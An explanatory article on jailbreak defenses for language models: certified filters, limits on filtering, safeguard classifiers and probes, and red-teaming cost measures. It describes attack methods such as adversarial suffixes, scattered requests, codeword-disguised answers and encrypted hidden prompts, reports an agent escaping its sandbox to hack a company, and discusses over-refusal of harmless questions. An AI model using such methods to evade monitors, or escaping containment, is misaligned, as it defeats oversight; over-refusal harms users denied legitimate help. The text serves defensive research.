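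Nobody can compute p exactly, so they estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. The table shows the results on 500 ImageNet pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labeled correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one in the first column.

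| Certified radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize.

These changes are small compared with the ones researchers use in adversarial training, where the usual ImageNet limit is 4/255 per pixel. An attacker who uses all of that limit on a 224 by 224 colour picture makes a change of Euclidean size 6, twice the largest radius in the table. But adversarial training results show only that particular attacks failed. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that adding adversarial training to the smoothing method gave the best certified radii for Euclidean changes at the time.

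### Erase-and-check

Text has no natural equivalent of the norm ball around an image, so certifying a defense requires choosing what the attacker may do. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, let the attacker add tokens to a harmful request but not change the request itself. Their defense, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text harmful or safe.

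Suppose a reader asks the publisher's chatbot "Who is the murderer?" and adds three tokens of gibberish that fool the filter. Erase-and-check runs the filter again with the last token deleted, then the last two, then the last three. The third deletion leaves only "Who is the murderer?", which the filter flags, so the system blocks the message. This works for any suffix up to the maximum number of tokens erased, whatever it contains.

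The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. This was 92% for a filter made by prompting Llama 2, and 100% on 120 test requests for DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned. Without the erasing, DistilBERT detected none of the harmful requests after an attacker added 12 optimized tokens.

Kumar and colleagues could block a message if any shortened version of it was flagged as harmful, because users rarely want to make a harmless request look harmful. They showed that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could certify only suffixes of up to half the maximum number of erased tokens.

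The drawback is that a harmless message has to pass every check, and erasing words can make it look harmful. "How do I shoot a friend's wedding?" becomes "How do I shoot a friend" without its ending. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to reduce these false alarms, and the system then passed 98% of harmless prompts with up to 20 tokens erased. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts, on topics like Marie Curie and Halloween, so the test probably understates false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

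The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. If they must form a suffix, erasing up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter them through the message, the defender has to check every combination of deletions, and there are about two million ways to delete up to six tokens from a 35-token message. On harmless prompts averaging about 14 tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds to cover two scattered tokens and 28 seconds to cover six.

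The proof works only if deleting part of the prompt leaves a request that the filter recognizes. Deleting words from "Who was the murderer?" or from a request for the diary entry can't produce "Who is the murderer?", so the filter has to recognize those rewordings on its own. Kumar and colleagues left changes to the request itself for future work. Their guarantee therefore mainly covers the gibberish suffixes found by automated search, not the rewordings that people and language models use against current systems.

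### SmoothLLM

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted randomized smoothing to text after noticing that optimized suffixes are fragile. Randomly replacing 10% of a suffix's characters cut its success rate on Vicuna from 98% to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then takes a majority vote on whether the model gave harmful help and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

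The certificate assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. The chance that one randomly altered copy of the prompt defeats the attack can then be calculated by counting. At least half of ten copies will defeat the attack 99.4% of the time if that chance is 80%, but only 15% of the time if it is 30%.

Image smoothing measures the vote on the original picture and then limits what any attacker can do with small changes to it. The SmoothLLM formula instead assumes the attack is fragile, even though the attacker chooses the attack. A harmful request in ordinary sentences usually still makes sense with a few typos, so it need not be fragile. Robey and colleagues describe the assumption as a simplification. Their results fit this concern, since SmoothLLM only halved the success of the rewording attack PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4, although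 it reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

SmoothLLM runs the model once per copy, typically up to 20 times for each prompt. The typos also make ordinary answers worse. With 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of common sense about physical objects fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the original prompt when the vote finds no harm avoided most of this loss.

### Limits from above and below

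A failed attack sets only an upper limit on robustness, while a certificate sets a lower limit. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied both limits in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They attacked each defended system as a whole and dropped gradients from the search, which raised the attack's success rate in one comparison from 42.7% to 88.0%. Under this attack, four defenses that use no randomness, including a perplexity filter, had between 0% and 2% robustness on three open models.

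The same attack seemed to succeed on about a third of requests against SmoothLLM, far more than in the tests by Robey and colleagues. The judge only looked for refusal phrases, so it may have counted some harmless replies as successes, since models sometimes answer garbled prompts by saying that they make no sense. Chen and colleagues suspect that the attack also missed some real failures, because randomness can stop an attack from finding them.

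They therefore derived certificates for harm detectors that see a randomly altered prompt. The simplest case hides each token with probability β. If the detector flags a share p of the masked copies of a harmful request, and the attacker replaces d tokens, the share it flags afterwards is at least

p − (1 − β^d)

With probability β^d the mask hides all the replaced tokens, and the attack makes no difference. The formula assumes that the attack succeeds in every other case. With β = 0.9 and p = 99%, the share is at least 52% after six replacements but could fall to 47% after seven. So a certificate for six tokens requires a detector that nearly always recognizes the request with 90% of the tokens hidden.

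Swapping tokens for random ones works at least as well as hiding them. Chen and colleagues used this method to certify a GPT-4o detector against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. A Llama 3 detector reached 6.41 when the attacker could only alter a region at the end. Both figures are well below the roughly 20 tokens that standard attacks add. The certificates cover only the detector, and Chen and colleagues say that certifying the model's own answers may still be difficult in practice. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats part of the prompt as fixed and randomly removes parts of the rest. This cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, but the guarantee still covers only a limited number of changed tokens.

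A very large radius would be undesirable for text. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 extra tokens can make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A detector certified against every 20-token change to the harmful request would have to block the harmless version too.

### Why no filter can be complete

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a filter on a model's answers cannot catch everything, because a user can ask for the answer in code. Moving every letter three places along the alphabet turns "gardener" into "jdughqhu", which a filter could learn to decode. But the user may choose any reversible code, including one in which a sentence about the weather stands for "The gardener did it." A filter that has access only to the answer, and not to the codes the user knows, cannot guarantee that any text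 is safe, so it would have to block everything to ensure that no secret gets through.

The proof assumes that the model can carry out any coding instruction exactly. Language models make mistakes at this, though fewer with a code interpreter. A filter can also read the user's request and notice the instruction. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the instruction may be a program, and by Rice's theorem no general method can determine what every program will do. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to computers with unlimited memory.

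In practice, a reader who does not know the murderer cannot choose the weather code in advance, so they need a general method such as encryption. A filter could block text that looks encrypted.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe splitting a request into harmless parts, as in the earlier example of asking for each suspect's alibi. Their example is ransomware, which an attacker could assemble from ordinary functions requested in separate conversations. The attacker must know how the parts fit together, although the model may explain that too. No filter that judges each answer separately can stop this without blocking many useful answers. They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use tools such as access controls and monitoring.

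### A cryptographic result about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, showed that a request can be encrypted without looking encrypted. Their proof concerns a filter on incoming prompts that has much less computing time than the model and cannot see the model's internals.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many processors. In a standard version, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. With n = 77, starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the repeated squaring by dividing 2¹⁰ by 6 × 10, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then computing 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is so large that only its maker knows the factors.

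The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. They then generate an innocent-looking prompt with a language model, using the encrypted message in place of the randomness that normally determines the model's word choices. The target model recovers the encrypted message from those word choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

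The theorem has three main premises:

1. Time-lock puzzles exist, which is a common assumption in cryptography.
2. The filter runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that otherwise the developer could use the filter in place of the model.
3. The model looks for hidden messages and obeys them.

The third premise limits the result most. Ball and colleagues proved that such a model can exist, but they did not show that any company's model behaves this way, and an ordinary chatbot would just answer the innocent text. They concede that their model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts.

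They also proved versions that defeat filters with more computing power, but in those versions the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key of its own. Their result on output filters relies on a specially constructed definition of harm, in which a puzzle hidden in an answer makes the answer harmful.

The theorem shows that no single fast outside filter can be guaranteed to work on every possible model. That matters to a customer who suspects a model has a hidden backdoor. The theorem does not estimate how often filters fail on models trained in the usual way, and it does not cover filters that read the model's internal values. Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment", which goes well beyond what they proved.

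### Estimating rare failures

Developers who cannot prove that a model never fails can try to estimate how often it does, but plain testing is slow. If a model gives no harmful answers in 500 tries, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a faster way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a single prompt. The tester makes an unsafe version of the model, samples answers from it, and weights each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in five, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples. With 500 samples from the original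 model, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing a failure.

A model that answers millions of prompts will receive some that are more dangerous than any in the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how dangerous the worst of them would be. They measured the chance that each test prompt produces a given harmful answer and examined how the highest chance grows with the number of prompts. For example, if the highest chance is 1 in 10⁶ among 100 prompts and 1 in 10⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the highest chance will be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 among 100,000.

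Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also found that small chances add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing out the harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

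Both kinds of estimate depend on which prompts the tester uses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts. Jones and colleagues assumed that future prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers would not adapt to the model.

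Carlini argued in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that a guarantee against attackers would also cover accidents, because if someone trying to cause a failure cannot do it, chance will not do it either. The argument is sound when the attacker could have chosen any input that might come up by accident. A certificate for small pixel changes does not meet this condition, because it does not cover a photograph taken at an angle.

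The argument does not work in reverse. Suppose one prompt in ten billion gets the publisher's chatbot to name the murderer every time. A billion ordinary prompts would have only about a 10% chance of including one, so the chatbot would look safe. But an attacker who finds one can use it as often as they like. Greedy coordinate gradient search finds prompts of this kind, which no ordinary user would type.

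## Protecting a deployed system rather than a single model

An attacker who finds one working prompt can reuse it until somebody notices and blocks it. In the standard test of an image classifier, the attacker worked in private on a copy of a fixed model, so nobody noticed or blocked successful attacks.

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can combine the model's refusals with other defenses. It can put safeguard classifiers around the model, keep the weights secret, monitor each account, and change the system the day after an attack. It can also guard a few dangerous subjects heavily and the rest lightly. All of these defenses help, but attackers have ways around each of them, and most are lost if the company publishes the weights.

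### Refusing more than necessary

A model that is allowed to refuse can also refuse harmless questions near a dangerous subject, which leaves attackers less room. Adam Gleave, who co-founded and runs FAR.AI, gave an example in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. When he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model.

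Gleave expects companies to keep wide margins like this wherever they earn little money. Biology suits wide margins because the dangerous questions are fairly easy to separate from the rest. Chemistry is harder because international treaties list the chemical weapons agents, so the sensitive part is manufacturing, which overlaps with ordinary industry. Computer security is harder still, because writing hidden malware resembles writing a device driver, and companies make much of their money from programming. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives the same reason why misuse in this area is hard to block without also blocking legitimate work.

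Over-refusal can also hurt defenders. Gleave recounted that an OpenAI agent under test broke out of its sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because closed models refused to help.

Companies can reduce the damage by giving vetted users wider access. The publisher of the detective novels could give its editors staff accounts that let them discuss the murderer with the chatbot, while the chatbot refuses to do so with everyone else. But this only helps people the company has had time to check.

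A safety score that counts only refusals would reward a model that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that avoids this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, so it leaves out many of the requests that are hardest to classify as harmful or harmless.

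Guarding a few subjects heavily makes them harder to attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff attack most leading models. On one model, the staff took about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A company can therefore truthfully report good results on biological weapons while people post jailbreaks of the same model online.

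### Constitutional Classifiers

In 2025 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, the best-documented example of safeguard classifiers around a commercial model. The developers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. A language model turns the list into many example conversations, and the developers train the classifiers on these. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues reported that the system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

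Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways past this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking material, such as a long computer program, and have the model put it back together. They could also have the model disguise its answer. If a reader tells the publisher's chatbot to call each suspect by a kind of weather, a classifier that sees only the answer can't tell that "It was the rain" identifies a suspect.

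Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the preceding conversation. With that context, it can identify what "rain" stands for. If it misses a scattered request in the user's messages, it can still catch it in the answer, where the model often reassembles the pieces. The general limits on filters described in the section on proof still apply, since a user can split a request across separate conversations.

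To compare the designs, Anthropic paid red-teamers to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight, each with at least half the harmful detail an unprotected model would give. The table includes two later designs, explained below.

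| System | Computation, compared with the first design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

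The exchange classifier had about half as many high-risk jailbreaks per query as the first design. But the counts are small, and chance would produce a difference this large in the exchange classifier's favour about one time in four if the two systems were equally robust. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the first design, a difference chance would produce less than one time in twenty. Some improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain. The tests also differed, because the first two systems protected different models and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes for the later tests.

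Four of the thirteen jailbreaks of the first design answered all eight questions, and red-teamers reported spending 27 hours on average to find them. Only one jailbreak of the exchange classifier answered all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. About 1,700 hours of red-teaming against the final system produced no jailbreak that answered all eight at half the detail. The one high-risk jailbreak of that system took 30 hours to find.

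The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% comes from Sharma and colleagues' own deployment. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their version of the older design. By their measurements, the final system refuses about a third fewer queries than the older one and slightly more than the two systems in between. Still, one refusal in 2,000 queries is low, and some of the refused queries will have been harmful.

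### Making the classifiers affordable

The exchange classifier required 50% more computation than the first design, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. This first stage screens all traffic and passes about 10% to the exchange classifier. It can tolerate many false alarms because a flag leads only to a second check.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which reuses activations that the protected model computes anyway. For each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. For an open model with 27 billion weights, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion.

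A probe that scores every token can easily raise a false alarm on one odd word, so its scores are averaged over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −1 each, the average is about −0.4, which indicates harmless text.

A second problem is that a harmful conversation may begin the same way as a harmless one. If the training data contains one of each with the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout that opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token's loss by the exponential of its score. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. Without the averaging and the weighting, more jailbreaks got past the probe.

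The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system blocks the exchange if 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's score is too high. On about 7,000 red-teaming conversations, combining the two worked much better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

Gleave is more cautious about probes. He warned that if an attacker can find inputs that hide the harm in the model's activations, any defense that relies on those activations will fail along with the model. His warning is compatible with the results from Cunningham and colleagues, who measured the mistakes on jailbreaks that people had already collected, not on attacks designed against the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that Google DeepMind also deployed probes, and that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Better designs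 fixed much of this, but did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The final system has had less outside testing than the older ones. Experts outside the paid red-teaming programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version that had no probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated attacks have since got past deployed classifiers of this kind.

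Attacks complicated enough to beat the classifiers can also make a model's answers worse, as defenders once hoped, but Zhu and colleagues found that this effect shrinks as models improve. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions without an attack, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that disguise requests and answers. When Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its usual score, while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at length, lost 7.7%. The researchers recommend that developers stop relying on this loss as a safety measure.

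### Secret and published weights

Keeping the weights secret limits attackers to black-box methods, such as searching for an attack by trial and error or developing one on an open model and hoping it transfers. Gleave thinks transferring such attacks has become harder because companies' training methods have diverged.

If a developer publishes the weights, almost all the other defenses in this section stop working. A person who downloads the model can run it without any safeguard classifier and can remove its refusals with some further training. The developer cannot see their requests, close their account, or patch their copy. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open-weight models without safety classifiers, as a determined attacker would run them.

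Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. Davies likewise reported much less progress on models whose weights attackers can change. Gleave expects that if every American company adopted the best available safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models.

The defense he finds most promising for these models is to leave dangerous material, such as papers on weaponizing anthrax, out of the initial training data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models. An attacker can still train the missing knowledge back in, but this takes far more data and computation than removing refusals. The approach works much better for subjects that few users need than for computer security, because a model that can write good software already has much of the knowledge an attacker wants.

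### Watching accounts

Someone attacking an image classifier could fail a million times without consequences, but someone testing jailbreaks on a commercial chatbot leaves a record. The company can close an account that repeatedly triggers its safety classifiers.

Gleave considers this a weak defense for now, because attackers can open new accounts. Anthropic has barred customers based in China, for example, but he said everyone he knows there has a Claude account, often through resellers. Legitimate services that resell access to many companies' models cause a similar problem, because the developer may not know which customer sent a request.

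He suggests a minimum deposit instead of identity checks. A company could require a $500 deposit to use its newest model and keep the unspent part when it closes an account. An attacker who lost 20 accounts while searching for a jailbreak could then lose up to $10,000. Honest users would spend the money on the service anyway and could stay anonymous, although some could not afford the deposit. The deposit would deter casual attackers but make little difference to a government.

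Account records can also help with requests that are ambiguous on their own. A question about a chemical may be innocent, but it probably isn't if the same customer then asks how to hide the exhaust from the police. A company that tracks how each account behaves can loosen its restrictions for users with a good record and tighten them for others. Attackers can respond by spreading their questions across accounts or companies.

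### Patching after an attack

A company can change a deployed system after an attack. Retraining the main model is slow and expensive, but the company can quickly and cheaply retrain a separate classifier when it learns of a jailbreak. Gleave compared jailbreaks of the best-defended models to zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. An attacker may be able to use one on a few targets without being noticed. If they use it on a large scale, somebody notices, the company fixes the flaw, and the exploit stops working.

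Defenders of image classifiers never had this option, but it works only if the company detects the attack and considers it worth fixing. An attacker who needs one set of instructions may get them before the company notices. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reported universal jailbreaks it considered severe, one developer replied that they were not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of output as an emergency.

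A patch may also be too narrow. Companies often block the exact text of jailbreaks that circulate online, so *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) rewrote known tricks instead of copying them. Many of the rewritten versions still worked on two leading models. Patches broad enough to stop whole families of attacks risk more false refusals, as happened with the training against past-tense requests.

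How much patching helps is therefore uncertain. Gleave's account is based on experience testing these systems, but it doesn't include figures on how long jailbreaks keep working, which would be the most useful measure.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

A system that attackers can eventually break may still be much better than one they can break in minutes. FAR.AI's leaderboard measures this difference by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend on a model to find a universal jailbreak. It is meant to compare companies' whole systems, with all their safeguards switched on.

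Timm and colleagues describe the test as follows:

1. They collected 67 known techniques, such as posing as an authority, putting a request into code, or following up with a request for more detail.
2. They combined these into 1,000 jailbreaks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.
3. They tried each one on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.
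4. Jailbreaks that worked on at least half of the requests in a domain went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on half went on to the full set of 72.
5. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

Three automated judges had to agree that an answer gave real help, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. These are the results from July 2026:

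| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert jailbreaks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if any exist |

Most of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 worked. Even the two weaker models had no universal jailbreak for biology, which fits the pattern of companies protecting that subject first. Grok's previous version had ten universal jailbreaks for biology, all found with the expert's help, and its developer evidently fixed those but not the ones in other domains.

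The $58 and $278 are simply the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. That is not quite what an attacker would pay, since they need only one jailbreak and many of those found are minor variations of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × jailbreaks tried before one works × attempts per jailbreak

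If, hypothetically, an attempt costs 10 cents, one jailbreak in 50 works, and the attacker needs 20 attempts on average to judge each one, finding a working jailbreak costs about $100. Measured this way, the cost outside biology ranged from $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These amounts depend heavily on how efficiently the attacker spends. If the attacker runs the full test on every jailbreak instead of quickly screening them first, the typical cost rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues found the same ranking of models under every setting they tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

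Timm and colleagues calculated the $14,000 figure differently because no jailbreak worked. They computed the cost as if about three had, since three is roughly the largest expected number of successes that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding none. The figure therefore depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of the model, and a larger test that also found no jailbreaks would give a higher one. This is why Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same figure, and why it is not evidence that either is safer.

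FAR.AI adds other caveats. The test used only static attacks, and attacks that adapt to the model's responses tend to work better against strong defenses. The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The judges missed about a quarter of the jailbreaks that people identified in a sample of 600 answers, and nobody checked whether the harmful instructions were correct. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI describes the result as a minimum that every model should meet, not as proof that a model is secure.

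Within those limits, the comparison is useful because a static test can show that a defense fails, even though the record on image classifiers makes clear that it cannot show that a defense works. Finding a working attack for $58 is good evidence of weakness, regardless of what a more skilled attacker could have done.

### How many hours, and how many attempts

The time skilled attackers need is another measure of how difficult an attack is. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes and the second in more than seven hours. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a rise from minutes to several hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

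Davies called hours a rough measure. For the first model, his team used an attack that was already public, so part of the difference in hours comes from reusing an old attack rather than inventing a new one. But his team also became more skilled over time, which would make the later models look weaker than they were. By 2026, Gleave said FAR.AI took on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models, but the two organisations may not use the same standard.

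Davies attributes the gains to companies' investment in classifiers and special training, though at the time his team had still broken every model it tested. Greater intelligence was not the main cause. In a competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has the most recent figures. In a public competition from 16 to 27 November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded with 2.8% of them. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on the most robust of 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% on the least robust, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Among the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4% and 2.9% of attempts in Gray Swan's separate tests of chemical and biological misuse, and Gemini 4 Neon failed on 5.7%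 and 6.2%.

Even at a failure rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of at least one success over 1,000 independent attempts. At 11.4%, 20 attempts would give a 91% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, which can make a large difference. If one attacker in a hundred knows a method that works 30% of the time, and the others know none that work, the average success rate is also 0.3%, but 99 attackers never succeed and the other succeeds after about three attempts. The competition seems to lie between these extremes, since only 1,179 of 4,508 participants had any success.

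A success in the competition is not necessarily a universal jailbreak, and a company might close a real account long before its thousandth attempt. But a per-attempt success rate is a poor measure of safety without some idea of how many attempts attackers get and who they are.

### Why one sceptic changed his mind

Gleave worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and spent much of it arguing that attackers would keep the advantage. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said defenders now seem to have the advantage in one case, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long conversation. He gave two main reasons.

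A company can protect a deployed system with several defenses, and an attacker has to get past all of them repeatedly. If two defenses each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get through both.

Gleave's second reason is that getting useful help with a weapon takes more than changing one output, which is all an attacker needs to do to fool an image classifier. The model has to understand the request and work on it for thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor. FAR.AI's testers can usually jailbreak the model itself, but Gleave said it is hard to keep the model from mentioning the harmful plan in its written reasoning, where a separate classifier can catch it. If he could have only one defense, he would choose a monitor that checks both the reasoning and the answer.

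There are good counterarguments to both reasons. Defenses often share weaknesses, and if the two in the example miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Gleave agrees that the layers are correlated, and he prefers a few strong defenses to many weak ones. Monitoring the reasoning also works only while models write it in readable form. At a FAR.AI workshop, companies worried about their secrets resisted even a proposal that developers tell each other before training models to reason in an unreadable form.

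FAR.AI's own results also qualify the point about understanding. Half of the leaderboard's requests openly stated a harmful purpose, and without a jailbreak the models refused essentially all of them. But once a jailbreak worked, these requests were barely harder to get answered than technical requests that hid their purpose. A model can evidently recognize what the attacker wants and still help, so this part of the defense depends on the separate monitor.

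In December 2025, before Gleave's interview, Davies said defenders were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries, because his own team had invented better attacks each time the defenses improved. The two disagree less than it seems, since Gleave also said that well-resourced experts can still break every model, and that present defenses are probably not enough against a government or a rich criminal gang. He is optimistic about making attacks too slow and expensive for most people.

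It also does not extend to every attack on a language model. An attacker who plants an instruction in an email does not need the agent that reads it to cooperate for thousands of tokens, since a single forwarded file may be enough. In that respect, prompt injection is closer to making a classifier mislabel an image.
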